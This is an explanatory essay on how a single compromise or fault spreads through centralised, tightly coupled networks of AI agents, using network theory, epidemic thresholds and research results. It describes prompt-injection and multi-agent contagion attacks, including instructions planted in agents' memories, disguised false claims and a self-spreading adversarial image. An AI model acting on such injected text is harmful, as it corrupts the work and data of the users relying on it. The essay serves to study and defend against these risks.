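# How one compromised point can expose a whole linked population: the fragility of centralised AI networks

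## What makes an AI network centralised and tightly coupled?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, memory and messages to do more than answer a single question. It may book a flight, edit a file or write to another agent. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pass work or messages to one another. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) expect each agent in such a system to act on its own for a time and to recognise when it has to hand control to a person.

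Many agents depend on the same supervising agent, the same message board, or the same model, trained and served to everyone by one company. Any of these can fail or be taken over by an attacker. A part of the network is compromised when it acts on an attacker's instructions or on a planted error; a failure without an attacker is a fault. Either can stay where it began or spread to thousands of other agents and the people who rely on them. Whether it spreads depends largely on how the network's members are connected. Much of the vocabulary for describing those connections predates AI agents and comes from a Cold War study of communications networks and a sociologist's study of industrial accidents.

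### Hubs and Baran's three networks

A network consists of nodes and links. In an AI network, the nodes may be agents, people or companies, and a link may be an exchange of messages, a right to give instructions or a dependence on somebody's service. A hub is a node to which many others connect. A network's topology is the pattern of connections between its nodes. With ten agents, a star (one hub connected to the other nine) needs nine links and puts any two agents at most two steps apart. A chain also has nine links, but a message takes nine steps to get from one end to the other. A ring has ten links, and a full mesh, in which every agent connects to every other, has 45. Much of the star's appeal is that it gives short routes with few links.

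Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), expect networks to change as AI systems take over roles from people. Networks may become much larger because software is easy to copy, faster because AI systems quickly transmit and act on information, and denser because a general-purpose system can connect to many kinds of partner.

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, wanted several hundred communications stations to be able to keep communicating after an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) drew three kinds of network. In a centralised network, or star, every station connects to one central node, and an enemy who destroys that node ends all communication between the rest. A distributed network is a grid or mesh in which messages can take many routes. The "decentralised" network falls between these two and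 is a set of small stars whose centres connect in a larger star, with an extra link that closes a loop.

Baran used "decentralised" to mean only that a network does not always rely completely on a single point, and he pointed out that losing a small number of nodes could still destroy communications in it. A company that replaces one supervising agent with five regional supervisors, each in charge of its own group, has built a decentralised network in this sense, but not a distributed one.

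Baran measured survival by the percentage of stations that survived the attack and stayed in contact with the largest single group of survivors. Star networks score poorly on this measure. If 10,000 stations are linked only through one centre and an attack destroys only that centre, all 10,000 still work, but the largest group still in contact is a single station.

His three types describe stations and the lines between them, but not who controls the network. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, defines centralisation by control: one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from the use of an internet function. Large cloud providers build in redundancy so that no one broken component brings the service down. But they also generally rely on a single codebase, uniform administrative practice and a unified control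 plane, the software from which operators manage everything else, and Nottingham notes that any of these might set off a widespread failure. Such a provider's cables might form a mesh while its control plane forms a star. Calling an AI network centralised therefore conveys little without specifying which links are meant, such as those for messages, software updates or permissions.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

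Topology also doesn't describe timing. Two networks may both be stars, but in one the hub's orders take effect within a second and in the other a clerk reads them first. The usual terms for this difference, tight and loose coupling, come from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his analysis of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The essay *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his definition of tight coupling: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs: processing cannot wait, the steps run in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Loose coupling allows delays, changes of order and substitutes.

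According to a university course's *Book Review* of the work, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking. By that standard, agents that act on each other's messages within seconds are tightly coupled unless someone has put a delay or a check between them.

Perrow's other dimension is interactive complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes it as the potential for components to interact in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected ways, in sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a linear system, by contrast, such as an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. Perrow used the two dimensions to sort whole industries. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so its failure is easy to understand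 but cannot be isolated. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take the class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through some seals and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. According to the *Book Review*, these four failures all happened within the first thirteen seconds, and cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. The operators followed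 their training and cut back the emergency injection of water, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow thought the staff would easily have dealt with any one of the four failures on its own.

He called this a system accident and distinguished it from the much more common component failure accident, in which one part breaks and, where coupling is tight, takes others with it. The same distinction applies to AI networks. A stolen password at a hub is more like the dam than the reactor, because the failure may be easy to understand even if it leaves little time to act. Several agents that each follow reasonable instructions but together produce a result nobody foresaw are closer to the reactor.

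Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but not his conclusion that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. They argue that tight coupling itself creates interactive complexity, so the two are not fully independent, and that designers can often reduce both. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Such an account would cover which agent acts on whose output, how quickly, and who could step in.

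### Central, tightly coupled or alike

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish between how centralised a network is, how tightly it is coupled and how similar its members are. Darius and colleagues, for instance, use "strong coupling" for the risk that arises when agents are too close and too similar, although agents can be close without being similar, and vice versa. A population whose members run the same, or nearly the same, model or software is usually called a monoculture.

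A network can be centralised without being uniform or tightly coupled. For example, a newsletter's correspondents might use agents from different developers and send all their reports to one office, where an editor reads everything before it goes out the following week. A false report would have to get past the editor, and it would take several days to reach readers.

A network can be tightly coupled without having a hub. For example, purchasing agents from different developers might be linked in a ring, with each one placing an order as soon as its neighbour does. No agent has more links than any other, but a mistaken order can still spread around the whole ring before a human buyer notices.

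Ten thousand identical copies of a freely downloadable model, running on unconnected computers, form a monoculture with no hub and no coupling. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The developer was a hub when people downloaded the model, but it is no longer one if it cannot change the copies afterwards.

None of the three properties determines who should be in charge. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need central decisions and complex systems need local ones.

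### Three routes through 10,000 assistants

One compromise can reach many members of a network through a common hub, through direct contact between members, or through a component they all share. In its discussion of networks, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers errors that pass from agent to agent. It also describes the few large "foundation models" on which many applications run as both critical nodes and a source of weaknesses shared by all the agents built on them.

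To see how differently the routes work, suppose that 10,000 people each have a personal assistant, an AI agent with access to their calendar, mailbox and payment account.

Suppose the assistants come from many developers and never write to each other, but all take instructions from one scheduling service. An attacker who controls the service can reach all 10,000 in a single step, but one who controls a single assistant can reach only its owner, unless the service copies what that assistant sends it into its messages to the others.

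If there were no central service and each assistant wrote directly to the assistants of twenty friends and colleagues, it would matter much less where the trouble started. Suppose one assistant is compromised, and every compromised assistant passes the compromise to one clean assistant in each round of messages. The number of compromised assistants then doubles each round and reaches 8,192 after thirteen rounds. A fourteenth would cover everybody if each message still reached a clean assistant, but by then more and more messages go to assistants that are already compromised, so the last part of the spread takes longer. The length of a round depends on how tightly the assistants are coupled. Thirteen rounds take thirteen minutes if the assistants answer at once and a round lasts a minute, but almost two weeks if each owner approves outgoing messages once a day, which gives someone a fair chance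 of noticing.

In the final case, those links are cut too, and all 10,000 assistants run copies of the same model. A compromise has no path from one assistant to the next, but an attacker who finds an input that misleads one of them has good reason to try it on the others. The attacker only needs a way to put it in front of them, such as a web page that many assistants consult. If 3,000 assistants open the page, the attack can mislead up to 3,000 of them, each when it opens the page. Faults can follow the same pattern without an attacker. If the model misreads a certain date format, it will tend to do so in every household that receives a letter with dates in that format.

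When 10,000 assistants hold their own copies of a model, each installation has to be fixed separately. A provider that runs one model for all of them can fix it for everybody at once, but the provider is also a hub, so an attacker who takes it over can reach every assistant that calls the model. Hubs and shared components often combine in this way. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a security company was the hub that sent out a faulty update, and the software that received it was the component that Windows computers around the world had in common.

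### Lost service, corrupted behaviour, exposed data

Trouble that reaches an assistant can also affect it in different ways. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. A NIST presentation describes violating availability as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and violating integrity as causing incorrect output. It ties privacy to information about training data, which is too narrow for agents that also hold mail, calendars and passwords. For a network of agents, the three harms are loss of service, corrupted behaviour and exposed data.

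Loss of service spreads from a system to those that depend on it. If the scheduling service goes down, every assistant that needs it stops scheduling, and the owners soon notice. The disruption usually ends when the service comes back or the owners switch to another one, though a backlog and some missed appointments may remain. Baran set out to limit this kind of harm, and spare routes are a good way to do so.

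A compromised part must keep working to spread corrupted behaviour. A scheduling service that an attacker controls does the most damage while its instructions still arrive on time and look normal. The compromise spreads to whatever acts on those instructions, and spare routes can spread it further because they may carry false messages as readily as true ones. Repair is also slower, because cleaning the service does not clean the 10,000 assistants, some of which may have stored the false instruction in memory, passed it on or already made a payment because of it. Somebody has to trace each of those effects, and a single assistant that keeps the instruction in its memory can start the spread again.

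Exposed data moves in the opposite direction, from the members to the attacker. A service that stores 10,000 calendars can leak all of them while every assistant keeps behaving correctly and no owner notices anything wrong. Restoring the service from a clean backup does not help the owners, because the attacker still has the copies. Owners can change passwords and withdraw access rights, and they may have to do so even for accounts the attack never touched, because a password found in one mailbox can let the attacker into an account elsewhere.

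## Why does the compromise of a hub reach so much of a network?

A hub can fail, or it can keep working under an attacker's control. Network scientists had studied the loss of hubs for years before anyone linked AI agents together. Their best-known result is about networks in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest.

### Networks that lose their hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of network with equal numbers of nodes and links. In "exponential" networks, most nodes have a similar number of links, and a node with very many is practically impossible. In "scale-free" networks, the number of links per node follows a power law, so most nodes have only a few links and a small number of hubs have a great many. Albert and colleagues removed nodes either at random, as faults would, or by targeting the few most important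 to keeping the network connected, as an informed attacker would. The scale-free networks tolerated random losses unusually well but were extremely vulnerable to the loss of a few chosen hubs. Albert and colleagues argued that communication networks such as the internet and the web have both properties.

A simplified calculation shows how one network can have both. It compares two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, every node has four links. In the hub network, 100 hubs have 202 links each, the other 9,900 nodes have two each, and nodes are linked at random. A connected group keeps growing if following a link leads, on average, to more than one further working node, and otherwise it stays small.

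If three-quarters of the nodes fail at random, the even network breaks into small groups, and a typical survivor can reach only about four others. This is because a link in that network leads to a node with three other links, of which an average of only 0.75 still lead to surviving nodes. In the hub network, about half of all links lead to a hub, so a link leads on average to a node with about 102 other links, of which more than 25 still lead to surviving nodes. The 25 or so surviving hubs connect more than a quarter of the survivors in one group.

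If an attacker instead removes only the 100 hubs, the network breaks into short chains in which a typical remaining node can reach about two others. This happens because each remaining node had two links, and slightly more than half of those links led to a hub. Removing any 100 nodes from the even network would have almost no effect.

The hub network does not always withstand random losses better than the even network. If half the nodes fail at random, the even network keeps about 85% of the remaining nodes in one group, while the hub network keeps only about 56%. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that experts know of several caveats to the 2000 result, but that these have received much less attention than the result.

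Another limit matters more for AI agents. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* confines its account of robustness to topology, meaning which nodes remain connected after others are removed. A compromised hub stays in the network, so Baran's measure, which counts the surviving stations still in contact, would show no damage. Working out how far the hub's messages travel requires a model of spread.

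### The condition for growth

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a model for teams of AI agents in *From Spark to Fire*. It tracks one false claim from round to round. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

Write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. The transmission rate β is the chance per round that an agent with the error passes it along a link. The recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it again, because it corrects itself, checks a source or simply forgets. One round then changes the probability as follows, where the product ∏ runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads:

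sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already had the error and kept it, and the rest covers a clean agent that picks it up. Neighbour j has the error with probability sⱼ and, if it does, passes it on with probability β, so the chance that it doesn't pass the error on is 1 − βsⱼ. The product of these probabilities over all neighbours is the chance that none of them passes it on, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one does. With β = 0.05 and two neighbours that certainly have the error, that chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

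Early on, when every sᵢ is small, two approximations make the equation much simpler. Almost every agent is still clean, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. And the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds is close to the sum of the separate chances (10% in the example, against the exact 9.75%). That leaves:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β × (the sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads)

The sum depends on who is linked to whom. A table can record these links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ, measures how strongly the network's shape can amplify an error. The corresponding pattern of probabilities across the agents is called the leading eigenvector. In this pattern, the values of each agent's neighbours add up to λ times the agent's own value. In a connected network with two-way links, an early error soon settles into this pattern wherever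 it began, and each round then multiplies the probabilities by 1 − δ + βλ.

The error grows if that factor is above 1, which happens when **βλ > δ**. Equivalently, it grows when the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one compromised agent compromises, is above 1. Here R is roughly βλ/δ.

### A ring, a star and a mesh of 101 agents

In an example network of 101 agents with two-way links, an agent with the error has a 5% chance per round of passing it to any given neighbour (β = 0.05) and a 20% chance of dropping it (δ = 0.2). The error grows only if λ is above δ/β, which is 4 here.

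In the ring, every agent has two neighbours. If all agents have the same value, adding up the neighbours' values doubles it, so λ is 2. In the full mesh, every agent has 100 neighbours, so λ is 100. In the star, the hub has value h and the leaves (the agents linked only to the hub) have a different value, l. Adding up the neighbours' values gives 100l for the hub and h for each leaf. Each sum must be λ times the old value, so λh = 100l and λl = h. Combining these gives λ² = 100, so λ is 10 and h is ten times l.

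| Topology | Links | λ | Change per round | R | Early course of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 101 | 2 | × 0.9 | 0.5 | Dies out |
| Star | 100 | 10 | × 1.3 | 2.5 | Grows |
| Full mesh | 5,050 | 100 | × 5.8 | 25 | Grows until most agents have it |

The star has one link fewer than the ring, but because all its links meet at one agent, an error that would die out in the ring grows in the star. At these rates, a star crosses the threshold once it has 17 leaves and a mesh once it has six agents, while a ring stays below it at any size.

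The star's R of 2.5 is an average over two very unequal steps. A compromised hub stays compromised for five rounds on average and could pass the error to about 25 leaves in that time, not counting repeats. A compromised leaf can pass it only to the hub, and by the same calculation does so 0.25 times on average. The error therefore multiplies by 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 over the two steps from leaf to hub to other leaves, which is a factor of 2.5 per step.

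The hub has ten times a leaf's weight in the leading eigenvector, so an error that starts at the hub contributes ten times as much to early growth as one that starts at a leaf. After two rounds, an error planted at the hub has reached about eight leaves on average. An error planted at a leaf has reached an average of about a third of one other agent, counting the hub and all the other leaves. In roughly four runs out of five, the leaf drops the error before passing it to the hub, and it spreads no further. In the rest, the hub gets the error, which is then about as dangerous as if it had started there.

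This is a mean-field model, which follows average probabilities and ignores the chance events of a single run. It treats neighbours' states as independent, although neighbours often have the same error because one passed it to the other, and it also treats senders' attempts within a round as independent. It gives all agents the same fixed β and δ, although a careful reviewer presumably recovers faster than a hurried coder. With only a few agents, an error above the threshold can still die out by chance, and one below it can still do harm before it disappears.

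The condition is also a poor guide to risk in one-way chains. If each agent reads only the one before it, no message returns to an earlier agent, and λ is zero however long the chain is. The condition therefore rules out growth, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last, which is enough to cause harm if the last agent publishes the result. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

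### What happened in real agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested whether the equation describes real agents by planting a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and recording how many repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. The fitted curves closely matched the observed ones. But the fitted δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly ever dropped the codeword once they had it. When δ is that low, nearly any network with two-way links is above the threshold. The trials therefore support the equation's account of how an error grows, but they do not test its prediction that errors die out when βλ is below δ.

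The fitted β also changed with the topology, from 0.67 in the star to 0.37 in the mesh. For five agents, λ is 2 in a star and 4 in a mesh, so βλ is nearly the same in both, at 1.34 and 1.48. The mesh had far more links, but each carried the codeword less reliably, perhaps because an agent that reads four messages attends less to each. The 101-agent example holds β constant, so it probably exaggerates the gap between the star and the mesh.

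The main experiments used six widely available software frameworks for building agent teams, two for each topology: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. The researchers wrote a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In the two stars, they compared planting the notice in the hub (a manager or supervisor agent) with planting it in a worker.

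The error reached 100% of agents in both frameworks when it started at the hub, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started at a worker. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, and it is large, a factor of about 6 in CrewAI and 10 in LangGraph. But the worker figures are oddly low. These teams had four agents, so an error that stayed with the worker where it began would already count as 25%. Averages below that mean that in many runs even that worker did not register as having adopted the error, and the paper does not explain why. Some of the gap may therefore exist because errors never took hold at a worker, rather than because the hub stopped them.

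The results also do not show that doing without a hub is safe. When the researchers planted the error where work normally enters each system, five of the six frameworks ended with every agent affected. LangChain, a chain, was the exception at 89.2%. The error reached every agent in the two meshes within three steps, as fast as in the stars, while in the chains it advanced one agent at a time. Several teams included an agent to review the others' work, but that did not reliably stop the error. The teams had only three or four agents each, which left little room for any topology to slow it down.

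Waiting also made the clean-up larger. When the correction came at the second step, about one round's worth of output already contained the error, compared with nearly four rounds' worth at the sixth. This count is bound to rise with time, but it shows how much later work depended on the mistake.

The researchers then acted as an outside attacker, who cannot change an agent's standing instructions and has to introduce a false claim through an ordinary message. They ran each combination of framework, task type and attack 60 times, and counted an attack as successful if the team's final product contained the error. When the false claim was stated plainly, the success rate was close to zero in most settings and highest, at 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics problems.

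Claims disguised as a legitimate part of the work succeeded far more often, but the two star networks differed. Attacks on LangGraph succeeded in 98 to 100% of runs, at least as often as attacks on the meshes (95 to 100%), while attacks on CrewAI succeeded in only 32 to 52%. Yet an error in the hub's own instructions had been just as harmful in CrewAI as in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how each framework routes and reuses messages. Fitting their equation to the attack logs gave a β of 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, so the chance of transmission per link was very different even in networks of the same shape. They also tested a layer that screens messages between agents, which works largely by lowering β. A hub that passes on less of what it receives can protect the agents behind it, but not once the attacker controls the hub.

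### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Teams of three to five agents provide little evidence about large populations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents and asked how many of them an attacker would need in order to change what the rest had already agreed on.

Their agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents meet, each proposes one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population. Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost far too much, so the researchers used policies that earlier work had extracted from four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). Each policy gives the probability that the model picks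 each word for every possible state of its memory. The researchers repeated the game with eleven pairs of words.

The researchers tested resistance with 10,000 agents and used the runs with 100,000 only to study how agreement forms. In the resistance tests, all agents initially agreed on one word. The researchers then replaced some of them with a committed minority of agents that always propose the other word. They ran the test 200 times for each minority size and looked for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in half of the runs.

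On the most unequal network, where agents had between 4 and 100 links, the median share of committed agents needed to tip the population was 2.6% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they occupied the positions with the fewest links. On a network with more equal numbers of links, the differences were smaller, with medians of 6.4% at the hubs, 12.8% at random positions and 15.4% at the least-connected positions. In every condition, the minority needed at the hubs was no larger than the one needed at random positions, which was no larger than the one needed at the least-connected positions. An experiment with groups of people put the tipping point at 25%.

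A hub's reach in a network seems to come mostly from its share of the meetings. Each meeting takes place along a link, so an agent with ten times the links takes part in ten times the meetings. In the paper, the median minority needed to tip the population was 2.5% of agents when it was made up of the best-connected, 16% when it was chosen at random, and 34.9% when it was made up of the least-connected. All three groups held about one in six of the network's link ends. The best-connected agents averaged about 55 links, against 8.6 for the whole population, which gave them about 16% of link ends. The random group also had 16%, and the least-connected, with four or five links each, had between 16 and 18%. The match is only rough because the medians pool many different conditions.

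This kind of attack needs only ordinary, stubborn agents in well-connected places. The attacker does not have to break into any agent or send any message that looks false, so the attack is hard to notice by inspecting agents one at a time.

The medians hide wide variation between models and words. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. For most of Llama's word pairs, between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 could overturn the model's less preferred word. In 27 other conditions, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population to overturn the convention. For three of QwQ's word pairs, one of the two words was so firmly established that even committed agents at the hubs of the most unequal network had to make up 97.7% of the population to overturn it. When a model prefers one word strongly enough, position in the network makes almost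 no difference.

Passaro and colleagues also compared a sparse network, in which every agent has four fixed partners, with a population in which any two agents can meet. They placed the committed agents at random in both. The table gives the median minority needed to overturn first the word the model prefers and then the other word.

| Model | Preferred word, four links each | Preferred word, all linked | Other word, four links each | Other word, all linked |
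|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The sparse network was clearly easier to tip for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's less preferred words. There was no consistent trend for QwQ's preferred words. The sparse network was harder to tip for Llama's preferred words, and topology had no significant effect for Llama's other words.

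That seems to conflict with the condition βλ > δ, because among networks in which every agent has the same number of links, as in both of these, fewer links mean a smaller λ and less spread. But the two models describe different processes. In the spread model, one successful message is enough to compromise an agent, and the agent can recover. In the naming game, an agent changes its word after hearing the other one repeatedly, and the committed agents never change theirs. Fixed partners can expose some agents to more repetition. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone meets everyone, each ordinary agent hears the attackers' word from them in a tenth of its meetings. If each agent has four fixed partners, about one in twenty has at least two committed partners and hears the word from them in at least half its meetings. These agents could switch first and then help to convert their neighbours.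 The paper does not test this explanation for tipping, but it finds that fixed partners sustain local agreements that differ from those of the wider population.

Topology sometimes changed the outcome even without an attacker. For three of the four models, agents took longer to agree in sparser networks, up to about twelve times as long. With 10,000 agents running GPT-4o's policy, "she" beat "he" in every run when every agent was linked to every other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each had four partners. A reversal like this occurred in two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reliably reached agreement.

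The agents only choose between two words, a much simpler task than booking flights or writing software. They cannot argue, check a source or notice that a neighbour never changes its choice, and longer memories or more than two options could move the tipping points. The policies also come from models that are no longer at the frontier. The order of the three positions is probably the result most likely to apply in other settings, since it held for all four models and follows from how often a well-connected agent takes part. The percentages are much less likely to apply.

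### Whether extra links add exposure or divide it

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) helps to explain why a mesh looks worse than a star in some models and better in others. In the paper's first model, each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, so an agent with more links communicates more in total. This gives a threshold of the same kind as βλ > δ, with a reproduction number proportional to λ. If each sender instead divides a fixed communication budget among its links, λ drops out of the threshold and every topology has the same reproduction number.

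In the example with 101 agents, suppose each compromised agent makes a total of only 0.1 transmissions per round, the same as an agent in the ring with two links at 0.05 each. The hub then has a 0.001 chance per round of reaching any given leaf, and the error shrinks by a tenth per round in the ring, the star and the mesh. The topology can still affect how far an outbreak gets before it ends. In simulations with 32 agents and a fixed limit on transmissions, the error reached at least seven agents in 16 to 28% of runs, depending on the number of links.

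Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions. Software can send a message to a hundred recipients almost as easily as to one, without weakening any copy, which supports a fixed exposure per link. But recipients have limited attention, and the low β that Xie and colleagues found in the mesh is consistent with some dilution.

Niu and colleagues also tested the fixed-exposure case with six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. They gave one agent a false answer and counted how many of its direct neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A third of the neighbours accepted the answer at each link count, so the average rose only because the agent had more neighbours. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33% when each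 had four or five.

This is a narrow test. The researchers told the agents how reliable each source was, and the agents followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six agents had a source of their own weak enough to be overridden, and the network with four links each already reached both, so adding a fifth link could not change any more answers. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents when each link is equally persuasive, but it provides little evidence about how easily agents accept errors in ordinary work.

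Cutting links can also make agents less accurate, because they use links to compare answers. In the paper's illustration, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. An agent needs answers from 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If a third of the agents that meet an error adopt it, evenly linked networks with 16 to 24 links per agent are both accurate enough and below the threshold for spread. If two-thirds adopt it, no network meets both conditions. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so real teams would need more links to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all.

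The effect of dividing attention is clearest in a model of opinion. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use a model that sociologists developed for groups of people, in which each member's final view is a weighted average of its own starting view and the views of those it listens to. They report that the model closely matches discussions among language-model agents. They then add one attacker that never changes its view and calculate what share of the group's final average opinion comes from the attacker.

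An attacker's share of the final opinion is always largest at the hub of a star, smaller in a full mesh and smallest at a leaf of a star. Suppose again that there are 101 agents, and that each ordinary agent gives half the weight to its own starting view and half to its peers, trusting all peers equally. By the paper's formulas, an attacker at the hub accounts for about 50% of the final opinion, against 2% in the mesh and 1.3% at a leaf. In the mesh, the attacker is only one of each ordinary agent's hundred peers. In the star, a leaf's only peer is the hub, so the hub receives all the weight the leaf gives to peers, however much the leaf trusts it compared with other agents. The hub's influence therefore does not shrink as the network grows.

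In this model, the leaves' attachment to their own starting views protects them. Abedini and colleagues show that if the leaves have no such attachment and go along with what they hear, a single stubborn agent in any position eventually wins over everyone connected to it, although this takes longer from a leaf than from the hub.

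## How does a compromise pass from one agent to the next?

In the spread models above, the transmission rate β combines several separate events into one number. All of these events must happen for a compromise to pass from one agent to a linked one.

### Entry, storage, retrieval and passage

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. If somebody asks an assistant to summarise a report that contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may mistake that sentence for an instruction. Security researchers call an attack that relies on this failure an indirect prompt injection. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the weakness arises because applications built on language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted outside content.

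A compromise spreads from one agent to the next only because agents write things that other agents read, such as messages, reports, code and shared notes. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari demonstrated this with planted text that copied itself between agents as they wrote to each other.

The full cycle has four stages. Suppose Alice's assistant reads a supplier's report that contains a planted instruction (entry) and saves the instruction in its memory as if it were one of Alice's preferences (storage). A week later, Alice asks for a handover note. The assistant consults its memory (retrieval) and includes the instruction in the note (passage). Bob's assistant reads the note, and the cycle starts again.

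A failure at any stage stops the compromise from spreading further. An assistant without lasting memory forgets the instruction when the conversation ends, so it can pass the instruction on only through what it writes before then. An assistant that remembers the instruction but leaves it out of everything it writes is still compromised, but it doesn't compromise other agents.

### The mathematics of random paired chat

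*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates how fast a compromise spreads when agents meet at random. In each round of the model, all agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question. Only the asker can pass the compromise on. A compromised asker passes it to a clean answerer with probability β. Each compromised agent also becomes clean again with probability δ per round.

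Write c(t) for the share of agents that are compromised at the start of round t. The chance that a given pair has a compromised asker and a clean answerer is c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, so new cases add ½βc(1 − c) to the share, while recoveries subtract δc:

c(t+1) = c(t) − δ c(t) + ½ β c(t) (1 − c(t))

While c is small, each round multiplies the share by about 1 + β/2 − δ, so the compromise grows only if **β > 2δ**. The 2 appears because a compromised agent asks the question in only half of its chats. This is the earlier condition βλ > δ with λ = ½, because each agent reads a question from one other agent in half of the rounds.

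If β is at most 2δ, the compromise dies out however many agents have it at the start. Otherwise, the share settles at the level where new cases and recoveries balance. Setting ½β(1 − c) equal to δ gives that level:

**c = 1 − 2δ/β**

With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are compromised. About 50 of those are askers in the next round, nearly all of them meet a clean answerer, and about 40 compromise it. Ten agents recover, so the total rises to about 130. When 7,500 agents are compromised, only 18.75% of the 5,000 pairs, or about 937, have a compromised asker and a clean answerer. These pairs produce 750 new cases while 750 agents recover, so the total stays the same even though individual agents keep changing state.

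The number of misbehaving agents can be lower still, because a compromised agent does not always act on the compromise. In the paper's example, compromised agents act on it 95% of the time, and just over 71% of the population misbehaves in any one round.

Gu and colleagues also calculated how long the spread takes. In the early phase, each round multiplies the number of compromised agents by a roughly constant factor, so a population a thousand times larger needs only enough extra rounds for the number to grow a thousandfold. Starting from one compromised agent among N, the number of rounds needed to reach a given share is

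T = 2/(β − 2δ) × (ln N + a constant)

where the constant depends on the target share and the two rates, but not on N. In the fastest case, with β = 1 and δ = 0, going from a million agents to a billion adds 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds.

That figure comes from a continuous-time approximation, in which newly compromised agents start spreading the compromise before the round ends. When chats happen in whole rounds, the number of compromised agents grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round on average, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, it takes about 26 rounds. In both cases, the extra time is small compared with the increase in population.

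### A million copies of a 2023 model

To test the model, Gu and colleagues ran the chats with actual AI agents. Every agent in the largest simulation used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023 that accepts text and images. Each agent had its own persona, a short chat history and an album of ten images. The agent asking a question sent an image with it, and the agent answering stored the image. The attack was a single specially prepared image that made agents likely to pass it on and to produce harmful output.

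Nearly all of about a million agents were compromised after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the experiment began with the image in 1,024 albums, so the starting share was one in 1,024. One of the paper's captions instead describes a single compromised agent at the start.

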